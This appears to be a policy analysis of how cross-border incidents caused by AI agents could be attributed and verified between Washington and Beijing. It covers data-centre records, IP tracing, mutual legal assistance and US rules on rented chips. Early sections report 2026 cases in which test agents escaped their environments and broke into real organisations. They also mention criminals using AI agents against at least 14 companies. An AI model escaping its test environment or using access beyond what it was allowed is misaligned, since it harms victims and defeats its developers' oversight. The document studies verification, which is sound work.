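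Google's case took about as long to become public. Its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's Ukrainian news report *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. The Indian Express covered the case in September, in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. The Ukrainian report calls it the first known escape of an AI system from a controlled test into real systems, but that can't be right if Anthropic's breaches began in April.

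The Anthropic and Google cases are weaker evidence about detection than the two OpenAI ones. Anthropic's announcement suggests that the company found its own incidents, but a victim may have noticed something earlier without knowing what it was. It is less clear who first noticed Google's.

### Where the agents' servers stood

Nobody has publicly shown that any of these agents ran on servers in a third country. No one appears to have published which countries the servers were in, even for the Hugging Face attack, which the companies have described almost minute by minute.

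The attack on Hugging Face nevertheless passed through computers that belonged to neither company. The agents used an outside base, a container (a sealed-off workspace on a shared server) that a customer had rented from the cloud provider Modal. Modal's technology chief said the customer had left the container open for anyone on the internet to run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). If investigators had asked Modal who was renting it, they would have been led to someone the agents had also exploited.

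The storage account was with another company, which OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The agents also harvested credentials from Hugging Face servers in four cloud regions, each a separate group of data centres. A government checking OpenAI's account independently might therefore need records from several companies, including one it couldn't name, and perhaps from several countries.

### Whether victims see intrusions and developers know the source

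The Hugging Face case suggests that victims see intrusions, while developers hold the records that identify the source. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes the July disclosures in roughly these terms, with OpenAI supplying the part of the account that Hugging Face couldn't.

The Medicare case doesn't fit that division, because the developer discovered the intrusion and the victim learned of it by email. Even the Hugging Face case fits imperfectly, because OpenAI's tools had raised alerts about the agents before the break-in, and Hugging Face had the name of an OpenAI server among its evidence. It is unclear when Hugging Face found that name or whether it knew the server was OpenAI's.

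OpenAI's records identified the source in both cases. But OpenAI was both developer and operator. It had trained the models, set the tasks and run the agents in its own test systems. Developers won't usually hold so many of the relevant records. In the port case, for example, the Brazilian firm holds the original instruction.

When someone other than the developer operates an AI agent, the best records can be on the machine where the agent ran, as a criminal case from 2026 shows. An attacker used Claude and Codex, agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, against at least 14 companies. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes how researchers recovered more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the attacker's instructions, from the machine on which the agents had run. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* names the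 researchers' firm as OpenAnalysis. The two developers presumably had some records of the same sessions, but the researchers could read the attacker's instructions without asking either of them.

The victim has the best evidence of what an agent did to its systems, and whoever ran the agent has the best evidence of who started it and why. Either may have its evidence for months without looking at it.

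### Incidents that nobody found

These incidents don't show how many others never came to light. They are also an unusual sample, because they happened during tests by large developers that kept extensive records and later announced what they had found. A criminal group or an intelligence service would have no reason to review its old sessions and notify the victims.

The list of public cases is probably incomplete, even for incidents that occurred in developers' tests. OpenAI disclosed six other incidents in September and is reviewing its tests back to November 2025. By the October hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age. A notice doesn't necessarily mean that an agent broke in, but far fewer than 100 organisations have appeared in public accounts.

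If victims and developers had searched for incidents independently, statisticians could use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many incidents both had missed. But these searches weren't independent. OpenAI began its review because of the Hugging Face breach, and Services Australia began looking because OpenAI told it to.

All the developers in the test cases in the table below are American, so these cases can't show whether Chinese developers have had fewer such incidents or have only announced fewer.

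| Case | Intrusion in 2026 | Who noticed first, and how | Time until then | Who identified the source | Further time until the victim knew the source | Source made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, through its own monitoring | About 2 days | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing records | About 7 days | 21 July |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by reviewing old tests | At most 54 days | OpenAI | At least 29 days to the email, then 1.5 days until staff read it | 24 September |
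| Anthropic's tests | From April | Apparently Anthropic | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear | 30 July |
| Google's test | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By September |

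## What changes when the agent runs in a third country's data centre?

OpenAI was both developer and operator in its 2026 incidents, so one company held the records that identified the source. When an operator rents servers abroad, several companies may each hold part of those records, and those companies may answer to different governments.

### From an instruction in China to a hospital in the United States

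Suppose a Chinese company that sells medical billing software wants to know what American hospitals charge. An employee tells an agent to collect price lists from hospital websites every night. The company runs the agent on servers in Johor, Malaysia, rented from a cloud provider registered in Singapore. The model comes from a second Chinese company, but the billing company runs its own copy on the rented servers. One night the agent reaches a hospital page that asks for a password. It finds one that a contractor left in a public file, logs in and copies the billing records of several thousand patients.

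The operator in China has the employee's instruction and the agent's settings, which are the best evidence of intent.

The agent's program, running in Johor, sends the text of the login page to the model, which returns a command to try the password. Both the program and the model run on rented servers that the operator controls, so the record of this exchange stays there and the operator can delete it. The Chinese developer would have a copy only if the operator had used the model through the developer's online service.

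The Singapore provider knows which customer rented the server, how they paid and which network address the server used at that hour. It may also log the server's connections, but it normally wouldn't see the operator's instruction. If the provider rents space in someone else's building, the building's owner has a lease with the provider, so may never learn the Chinese operator's name.

One or more telecoms companies then carry the connection to the United States. They may keep summaries of which addresses exchanged data, when and how much, though encryption usually hides the content from them. The hospital's log should record when the agent logged in, which account it used, which address it connected from and which files it opened.

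Real arrangements can involve even more companies. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 advanced Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. Aolani's investors include a Singapore venture capital firm, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* adds that Aolani would formally own and run the machines, that Aivres would supply them, and that it was not completely clear who was paying for the expansion. Aivres is the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. An investigator could reasonably treat the cluster as Malaysian, Singaporean, Caymanian, American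 or Chinese, depending on which company's records were needed.

| Who holds records | Country in the hospital case | What the records could show | How long they might last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | China | The instruction and the agent's steps | As long as the operator chooses |
| Developer | China | Nothing about a copy that the operator runs itself | Not applicable here; OpenAI's records of its own tests went back at least ten months |
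| Cloud provider | Singapore, with servers in Malaysia | The customer, the payments, the hours of rental and perhaps the server's connections | Probably years for payments, and weeks or months for connections |
| Owner of the building | Malaysia or elsewhere | Which provider used which space, and who entered | Probably years for leases, and months for entries |
| Telecoms companies | Several | Which addresses exchanged data, and when | Probably days to months |
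| Victim | United States | The login and the copied files | Varies; Services Australia apparently still had logs from nearly three months earlier |

The periods in the table are rough estimates, except for the two examples from 2026. Companies set their own periods, subject to contracts and local law. An operator can usually choose whether to pay its provider to keep more detailed logs.

A late report is difficult to check when records are kept only briefly. If a telecoms company deletes its connection records after 30 days, a government that received a warning after 83 days, as Australia's did, could no longer check the warning against those records. A government that wanted to avoid being checked could therefore wait a few months before sending a full and cooperative report.

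### Why the address points to the host state

Computers on the internet find each other by numerical addresses. Registries allocate blocks of these addresses to companies, and public databases list which company holds each block and roughly where the company uses it.

In the hospital case, the operator in China connects to the server in Johor to control the agent, and the server opens a separate connection to the hospital. The hospital can record only the address at the other end of its own connection, which belongs to the cloud provider. Investigators who looked up that address would find a company in Singapore or a location in Malaysia, and nothing about China. Because a provider may use addresses registered in one country on servers in another, the investigators might send their first request to the wrong government.

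Investigators need the provider's records and an exact time to trace an IP address to a customer, because providers reassign addresses when a rental ends and several customers can share one. OpenAI's and Hugging Face's timelines differ by nearly four and a half hours. Where customers rent servers by the hour, an error that large could lead investigators to an innocent company.

An agent's parts may also be in different countries. An operator looking for cheaper space or spare chips could run the program in Johor and the model in Indonesia, and store the agent's files in Ireland. American regulators evidently expect this. Their November rule on rented chips treats "linked data centers" as one site, even if they only share work over a network, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

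Suppose the provider moves the agent from Johor to the Indonesian island of Batam halfway through the night. The hospital's log would then contain addresses in two countries, which could look like two attackers. Malaysia could truthfully confirm that the agent had left its servers by midnight, and Washington might conclude that the incident was over, even though the agent was still working in Indonesia.

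Evidence can also leave the site after an incident, when a tenant moves out. Bridge Data Centres, which is controlled by the American investment firm Bain Capital, had reserved 68.4 megawatts at a Malaysian site for Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of giving Chinese customers access to Nvidia chips. ServerNews' *Bridge Data Centres выгнала из своих ЦОД сингапурское ИИ-неооблако Megaspeed* relays a Bloomberg report that Bridge gave the space to Zenlayer, a Los Angeles company, instead. Megaspeed has denied breaking the rules. An investigator who went there afterwards to look into an earlier incident would have found Zenlayer and had to look elsewhere for Megaspeed's servers. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that some data centres need American permission by 17 February 2027 to keep serving Chinese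 customers, so more tenants may move this winter.

### How much computing Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies rent computing power abroad mainly because American export controls stop them from buying the best chips at home. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, summarises a Financial Times report that the two companies train models in Singapore and Malaysia on clusters that non-Chinese companies own and run. In those cases, a non-Chinese provider holds the records.

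Estimates vary, but rented chips probably supply between a fifth and a quarter of China's AI computing. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected a share of about 24% by the end of 2026 and 31% by the end of 2027. The institute said three quarters of the data centres involved were in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* puts the institute's projections at the equivalent of about 1 million Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, this year and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The institute made these projections before the November rule.

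ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that roughly a fifth of all China's computing was rented as of November. Counting only clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, it put the rented share at a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, and warned readers to treat the numbers as illustrative. In April it had put the rented share of all China's computing at more than a third. Much of the drop seems to come from a new estimation method, not a change in how much Chinese companies rent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published that month, named remote access and smuggling as the two main sources of uncertainty in its estimate, and argued that Washington couldn't measure remote access without making providers identify their customers.

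Epoch AI, a research group, tracks big data centres using satellite images and company statements. ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor hold about 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. The biggest, run by a company called DayOne, has the equivalent of 584,000 H100s and 473 megawatts of power, but Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* (2026) lists the owner of the chips as unknown. DayOne gets 69% of its revenue from "a global technology company with a leading short-form video platform", which ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. So even at one of the most closely watched sites in the region, outsiders have to guess the main customer from the company's accounts.

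These figures are better evidence of where Chinese companies train models than of where they run agents. An agent's program can run on an ordinary server without AI chips, and one server with eight H100s is enough to run many downloadable models. The National Law Review (2026) calculates that the November rule starts to apply at about 95 such servers, so Chinese companies could still run agents in Johor even if Washington enforced the rule strictly.

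The number of possible small customers is very large. Malay Mail's *Chinese companies fuel Malaysia’s data centre boom amid rising AI demand* (2025) reports that tens of thousands of Chinese companies use Malaysian data centres, particularly to store data from social media, online shops and AI systems. The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026) reports that Malaysia had 55 data centres operating in November 2026, out of 117 approved projects.

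### Who should report the hospital break-in, and who could know about it?

Under the channel as Bessent described it, China should warn the United States because the model is Chinese. But the Chinese government would probably learn of the break-in only if the operator noticed it and told somebody. The developer has no log, and the Singapore provider has no obvious reason to contact Chinese officials. Those officials could demand the operator's records, but they would first need to know that something had happened.

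US investigators would start with the hospital's log and an address in Malaysia. They would probably suspect criminals first, since gangs often attack hospitals for ransom. When they learned how many Chinese companies rent computers in Johor, they might suspect the Chinese government instead. The operator would in fact be Chinese, but the government could easily have had no involvement.

Some invented numbers show how large that mistake could be. Suppose 70% of the provider's customers are Chinese and one in 50 of those secretly works for the Chinese state. If every customer were equally likely to have run the agent, there would be a 70% chance that a Chinese company was responsible but only a 1.4% chance that the state was behind it. If customers working for the state were 20 times as likely as the others to break into a hospital, the chance that the state was behind it would rise to about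 22%. Investigators can't work out from the address which assumption is right. They would need the operator's instruction, or intelligence about the operator. The address can also mislead them, because anyone who wanted the United States to blame China could rent a server in Johor.

### The same break-in with an American model

If the Chinese operator downloads an American model and runs it on the same servers, a rule that makes each government report incidents involving its own country's models would require Washington to warn Beijing about a break-in at an American hospital. Washington would not know what the operator had told the agent to do, so it might well contact Beijing to complain or ask questions rather than to give a warning. Beijing could truthfully reply that no Chinese model was involved.

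A rule based on the operator's nationality would give the duty to Beijing, which could at least question the company. But that rule fails in the port case, because the operator is Brazilian and neither party to the channel would have to report anything. The two governments could cover both cases if each agreed to send a warning whenever the developer or the operator comes from its own country. Sometimes both would report the same incident, which could be useful because they could compare the reports.

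Any rule based on the model also requires someone to identify the agent's model. Hugging Face couldn't tell from its own evidence whether its attacker was a commercial model or a downloadable one. If the hospital did recognise an American model, it might wrongly look for an American culprit.

### An American agent in the Gulf

The reverse of the hospital case would be an American agent that breaks into a Chinese organisation from servers in a third country. The Gulf is a likely place for those servers because American companies have invested heavily there. Khaleej Times' *Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (2026) puts Microsoft's past and planned spending in the United Arab Emirates at $15.2 billion from 2023 to the end of 2029.

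The biggest projects are not finished. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes a planned campus near Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Its first phase is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati company G42 is building with OpenAI and other partners. According to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026), the target for 2026 was 200 megawatts, and Khazna, the Emirati builder, said in August that it was on track to hand over capacity this year. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026) still classed the cluster as under construction on 18 November. Epoch expects it to reach full size in early 2028, with the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, roughly three and a half times the capacity of DayOne's site in Johor. It thinks G42 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them.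 For now, an American laboratory wanting servers in the Emirates would more likely rent them from an established American cloud company.

Suppose an American laboratory is testing an agent on servers in a third country, rented from an American provider. The agent gets out of its closed environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July, and uses leaked passwords to enter a Chinese water company's network. The United States should send the warning, since the model is American. Because the laboratory both developed and operates the agent, and the provider is also American, American companies hold nearly all the useful records apart from the water company's own log.

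Chinese investigators would find an address in the Emirates that belongs to an American company. A water company has little that a business rival would want, so the investigators might suspect that an American intelligence service was planning sabotage before they considered a failed test. They would have little evidence of their own to rule out such a plan.

The US government might not know about the break-in, because the laboratory may not have noticed it and no federal law specifically requires the laboratory to report one. But Chinese officials would find that hard to believe when American companies held so many of the records. In the hospital case, Chinese officials would have a better excuse for not knowing, because the provider's records are in Malaysia and Singapore. A government's silence looks more suspicious when its own companies hold the evidence, even if nobody has looked at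 it.

The hospital case is therefore easier to check than the Abu Dhabi one. Washington could put pressure on the provider and on Malaysia because both depend on American chips, but Beijing has no similar hold over an American cloud company in Abu Dhabi. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks that Chinese companies probably prefer third countries to data centres inside the United States because Washington can collect intelligence more easily at home. This suggests that hosting in Malaysia hides some information from Washington, though less than hosting in China would.

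Washington loses much of this advantage if a Chinese company also runs the data centre. Malay Mail mentions that Alibaba Cloud and ByteDance have set up their own centres in Malaysia. If the billing company had rented from one of them, the provider's records would belong to a Chinese company too.

### The host state as a witness

If the billing company had run its agent in Shenzhen, almost every record outside the hospital would be in China. Renting in Malaysia creates a second set of records within reach of a government that isn't a party to the dispute, and this makes a report easier to check.

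The provider's records could confirm that the customer existed, that it was renting the server at the time of the login and that the rental ended when Beijing said it did. They could also help show whether Beijing had left anything out. If the provider logged the server's connections, the log would include the other addresses that the agent contacted that night, which no single victim could know. A contact doesn't prove a break-in, but the list would give American investigators places to look. The records couldn't show why the agent was there, because only the operator has the instruction it was given.

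The host state is a neutral witness only if neither rival controls the records. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) examines 775 data centre projects outside the United States and finds that American companies run 48% of them by investment value. The host government may have legal power over an American-run site, but China is very unlikely to regard the company's records as independent.

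Washington would have a similar objection to sites run by Chinese companies, and host governments may not be able to inspect them on their own. The Diplomat's *Coded Dependence* (2025) argues that Huawei sets up and maintains its cloud services in Thailand, Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines from China, and that those countries can't audit the systems without Huawei's permission. That probably overstates the problem, since a government can threaten to close a data centre, though closing it wouldn't reveal what had happened inside.

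The best witness would be a provider with no ties to either country, but it can be hard to tell which providers qualify. Megaspeed was registered in Singapore, but it was part of a Chinese gaming company until 2023, and American officials were investigating who really owned it. DayOne's buildings in Batam may have ties to both countries. The American company Oracle reportedly leases them (Epoch AI, 2026), and the tenants who use the computing are probably Chinese, according to ChinaTalk.

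Malaysia has shown that it can identify its data centre operators and give them instructions. After the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, the Malaysian trade ministry had an agency tell operators not to host or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). Finding one server's connections on one night in June is much harder than sending operators a list of names.

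It is less certain that Malaysia would want to help. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026. The United States was the largest foreign investor, followed by China and Singapore. Malaysia therefore has reason to treat the United States and China fairly, but also to avoid giving evidence against either. Washington may also restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion of the chip rules, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Beijing could argue that this pressure led Malaysia to produce evidence against a Chinese company. It would probably trust the Emirates even less in the water case, because so much of their AI industry depends on American partners.

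Providers may be even more reluctant than governments to share information with investigators. American regulators now say that some rentals to Chinese companies have been illegal since 2023, according to the National Law Review. A provider that named its Chinese customer to help explain a hospital break-in might be admitting that it had broken American export rules, and it could lose its supply of chips. The November rule also expects data centres to check who owns their customers, so providers should have better records than before, but the rule gives some of them a stronger reason to withhold those records.

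Going through a third country also takes time. Even OpenAI and Hugging Face, two cooperative companies in one country, needed a week to identify the source of the July break-in. In the hospital case, investigators might have to ask the building's owner for the provider's name, the provider for the operator's name, and the operator for the instruction. If each answer took a week, Washington would wait three weeks to learn whether it was under attack.

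Some evidence might be destroyed before investigators can collect it. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates. The National cites a Reuters report that the Emirates now plans to spread its AI campus over several smaller, better protected sites. That would make one strike less likely to destroy every copy of a record, but it would also give investigators more places to search.

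## Who can lawfully obtain the evidence held in the third country?

In the hospital case, American investigators would need records from a provider in Singapore and from servers in Johor, Malaysia. International law lets a state collect evidence on another state's territory, for example by copying a disk, only with that state's consent. This holds even if the investigating state is the victim and the evidence is about to disappear.

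The International Court of Justice applied this rule in its first case. In October 1946, mines in the Albanian waters of the Corfu Channel damaged two British destroyers and killed 44 sailors. Three weeks later the Royal Navy swept the channel without Albania's permission, partly to secure the mines as evidence. In 1949 the court held Albania responsible for the explosions but ruled that the sweep had violated Albanian sovereignty.

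Governments disagree about whether the rule covers investigators who log in to a foreign server from their own country. In 2000, FBI agents in Seattle used two Russian hackers' passwords to copy files from computers in Russia. An American judge accepted the files as evidence, and Russia later opened a criminal case against one of the agents. Private victims could also face prosecution. Hugging Face retrieved its attacker's logs from an outside machine, but a hospital that broke into the Johor server to do the same would probably commit an offence under Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act.

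An intelligence service might copy the records anyway, since international law doesn't clearly forbid spying. It would then struggle to show them to anyone without revealing how it got them.

### Asking the host state

The usual lawful route is mutual legal assistance, in which one government asks another to use its own laws to collect evidence. The United States has had a treaty for this with Malaysia since 2009. It has no general treaty with Singapore, though Singaporean law allows help to countries that promise to help in return. In the hospital case, the US Justice Department would write to Malaysia's attorney general, who could ask a court to order the data centre to produce its records. The department would send Singapore a separate request for the provider's customer file.

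Formal requests for evidence are slow. A review group appointed by President Obama estimated in 2013 that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. That estimate is old and covers only incoming requests, but even a request answered ten times faster would take about a month, and some telecoms records might be gone by then. Police can ask their foreign counterparts to have data preserved while the formal request is pending, but this helps only if they know whose data to preserve.

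Friendly governments also sometimes fail to help each other with investigations. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to assist its investigations into suspect server purchases, despite repeated requests. This might make Singaporean officials less willing to help when the Justice Department asks them for a customer file.

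Legal assistance is also meant for criminal cases rather than for checking diplomatic messages. The hospital break-in is a crime, so American prosecutors could make a request. But treaties often restrict use of the evidence to the case named in the request, and the United States might need Malaysia's permission before confronting China with it. A host state can usually refuse a request that would harm its security or other essential interests. Malaysia could plausibly argue that a dispute with China, a major investor and trading partner, would harm those interests.

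The United States and China have had their own legal assistance agreement since 2001. The United States could use it to request the instruction that the Chinese employee gave the agent. But Chinese officials would collect that evidence, so it would add detail to their own government's report and verify it only weakly.

### Ordering a company to hand over its records

A government can obtain records without going through the host state if it has legal power over the company that holds them. The American CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud companies under US jurisdiction to produce data they control, wherever they store it. In the water case, where an American laboratory rents servers in the Emirates from an American provider, US prosecutors could get a court order and have the records within days or weeks without asking the Emirati government.

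China could probably demand the same from Alibaba Cloud about a server in Malaysia, because China's Data Security Law requires companies to cooperate with police and state security investigations. So each government can get the records its own companies hold abroad fairly quickly, but for verification, the other government needs them.

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States sign agreements under which a partner's police can send orders directly to American companies, and American police can do the same with the partner's companies. Britain's agreement took effect in 2022 and Australia's in 2024. A partner must meet standards on privacy and the rule of law, so an agreement with China is very unlikely. China could not use a partner's access either, because the act bars partners from issuing orders to obtain information for a third government.

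Evidence is harder to obtain from the Singapore provider in the hospital case. If the provider does business in the United States, an American court might order it to produce the customer file. It could then face an American penalty for refusing or a Singaporean lawsuit for complying.

### Treaties that promise faster answers

The Budapest Convention of 2001 is the main treaty on cybercrime. Its Second Protocol, which opened for signature in 2022, would speed up requests for evidence held abroad. Police in one country could ask a provider in another directly for a customer's identity, with 30 days for a reply. If the provider refused, the police could ask the provider's government to enforce the order, with targets of 20 days for customer details and 45 days for connection records. The quicker emergency procedure applies only when someone's life or safety is at imminent risk.

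Few of the relevant countries can use the protocol. It needs five ratifications to take effect, and by early 2025 only Serbia and Japan had ratified it. Only parties to the Budapest Convention can join, and at that time China, Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were not parties. The United States and Brazil are parties to the main convention, so American police could use that convention to seek the Brazilian operator's records in the port case. However, the victim in that case is Chinese, and Chinese police could not use the convention to request the records.

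The UN Convention against Cybercrime has the opposite membership problem. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and about 70 states, including China and Malaysia but not the United States, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The convention provides for 24-hour contact points and for sharing electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It takes effect only after 40 ratifications, which usually take years. If both treaties take effect with roughly these members, Washington and Beijing will each have a faster route to third-country evidence, but in few of the same host states.

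### Asking the provider nicely

Voluntary disclosure is the fastest way to obtain the evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face compared records within a day of finding a reason to do so. A provider with no legal duty to answer a request may still answer it because it doesn't want an intruder as a customer.

The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of a customer's files or messages. It also restricts them from voluntarily giving account records to American government bodies, but not to foreign governments. An American provider in Abu Dhabi could therefore give Chinese police the laboratory's name because they asked for it, though few American companies seem likely to do so without first consulting the US government.

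In Singapore and Malaysia, the provider's main worry would probably be its contract with the customer, because both countries' privacy laws protect personal data and the name of a billing company isn't personal data. The patient records that the agent copied onto the server are personal data, though, and a request for a full copy of the disk would cover several thousand Americans' medical bills as well as the agent's log.

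### Laws that keep evidence at home

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Lawyers call this a blocking law. Fines for serious violations reach 5 million yuan, about $700,000. The rule applies only to data stored in China, so its text doesn't cover the agent's log in Johor.

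But the billing company itself is in China, and a 2018 law on international criminal assistance forbids anyone there to give evidence to a foreign country without approval. If the FBI emailed the company to ask for the employee's instruction, a manager who replied could break Chinese law. The Chinese government, which wrote the incident report, can approve the disclosure, so it decides whether anyone sees the best evidence for or against the report.

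The Stored Communications Act has a similar effect in the other direction. If the agent in the water case kept its instructions and working notes in rented storage, the Act would generally bar the American provider from giving them to Chinese police. The laboratory could still release them itself.

Some host states have gone further and agreed to treat part of a data centre as if it were abroad. Estonia keeps copies of important government databases in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonian permission. This arrangement, called a data embassy, helps protect a small country's tax and land records from an invasion. Bahrain extended the idea to commercial customers in a 2018 law, which keeps the data of customers from approved countries subject to their home country's law and courts. Saudi Arabia published a draft law with similar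 features in April 2025.

A scheme of this kind would remove most of the benefit of holding the evidence in a third country. If Malaysia had one for Chinese customers, Malaysian investigators would have about as little legal access to the server in Johor as to one in Shenzhen.

### Does the host state have to act?

The Corfu Channel judgment is also the usual starting point. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used against the rights of other states, so Albania should have warned approaching ships about the minefield. There was no direct proof that Albania knew of the mines, but the court inferred it from the close watch Albania kept on the channel. It reasoned that a victim with no access to the territory should have more freedom to rely on circumstantial evidence.

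That reasoning would help the United States less against Malaysia. Albania was watching a narrow strait, whereas the Malaysian government has no reason to watch every server in the country's data centres. It would normally learn of the hospital break-in from American officials, and any duty to act would start then.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a non-binding study by a group of international lawyers, applies the duty to cyber operations with "serious adverse consequences" for another state. Paralysing a hospital would probably meet that threshold, but copying price lists or shipping records might not. Most of the group thought a host state must take feasible steps to stop an operation that meets the threshold but need not monitor its networks in advance.

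In 2015, experts from 20 governments, including those of the United States, China and Malaysia, agreed at the United Nations on a weaker version, a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that international law already imposes such a duty, while Britain, Israel and New Zealand have said that state practice doesn't yet support one. The norm also covers only acts that are wrongful under international law, so a billing company's break-in may fall outside it unless a state was behind it.

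Even the strictest version requires the host to stop the harm, not to hand over records. Malaysia could comply by having the provider shut down the server, even if the provider then destroyed the evidence by wiping the disk for the next customer. Under another of the 2015 norms, also voluntary, states should respond to requests for help when someone attacks critical infrastructure from their territory.

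### The American rule on rented chips

The United States now has another way to make foreign data centres collect information about their customers. On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office, released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

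The rule requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere outside the United States if the supplier knows that the centre gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau or any other country under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832 and 758 of them exceed the limit. According to National Law Review, 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would too.

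A licence can also become necessary after the chips arrive. If a data centre begins renting out more than the limit to Chinese companies, the rule treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence, even if the centre's owner had no part in importing the chips. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

It is less clear whose computing counts towards the limit. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes adding up what all the covered companies receive at one site or at linked sites. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to track each customer group against the limit. The billing company's single server with eight H100s has a TPP of about 127,000, or 1% of the limit. On WilmerHale's reading, 95 such customers would together require a licence,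 and the provider would have to keep count of them. On Katten's reading, each customer could rent its server for years and stay far below the limit.

The customer checks are the most useful part for verification. A supplier must be able to show the Commerce Department what the data centre knows about its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. If the centre can't or won't say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that suppliers must also consider customers from other countries who train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. In the hospital case, an investigator could use these records to trace the name on the account to the Chinese company behind it.

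The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because American officials think smugglers are more likely to divert chips there. Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt, provided the supplier reports each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review (2026), these reports must list the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

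| Record | Who would have it | What it could help to check | What it would probably leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The data centre, the chip supplier and, on request, the Commerce Department | Whether a customer has a Chinese owner | Which customer was using an address at a given hour |
| Licence applications from centres with Chinese customers | Commerce Department | Which sites rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Sites below the limit |
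| Monthly shipment reports | Commerce Department | Where American companies' chips are in the five countries | Who rents them |
| Filings for exempt recommendation systems | Commerce Department | A customer's name and how much computing it receives | What else, if anything, the customer runs |

The rule behind the filings in the last row exempts computing that companies use only to recommend products or content, and Katten notes that systems that generate text or software don't qualify. If investigators traced an agent to chips covered by one of these filings, they would know that the filing was false or out of date, whatever the agent had done.

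These records identify owners and machines, but none describes an agent's actions. An investigator would still need the provider's connection log to link a machine to the hospital.

### Why the rule may make evidence harder to get

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. The Treasury Secretary also leads the AI dialogue with China. The department that would ask Beijing for candid answers about an agent in Johor has therefore just helped write a rule that could cut off the agent's owner from its chips. Unless the two roles are kept separate, a Chinese official has good reason to say as little as possible.

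China's foreign ministry immediately objected to the rule. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understanding, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* reports that he also promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests. One measure is already available under rules from January 2021, which let the Commerce Ministry order Chinese companies not to comply with foreign laws that it thinks wrongly interfere with their business in third countries. If the ministry used this power against the U.S. rule, a Chinese customer might have to refuse to disclose its ownership to its Malaysian provider. The provider would then have to drop the customer or risk its own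 chip supply.

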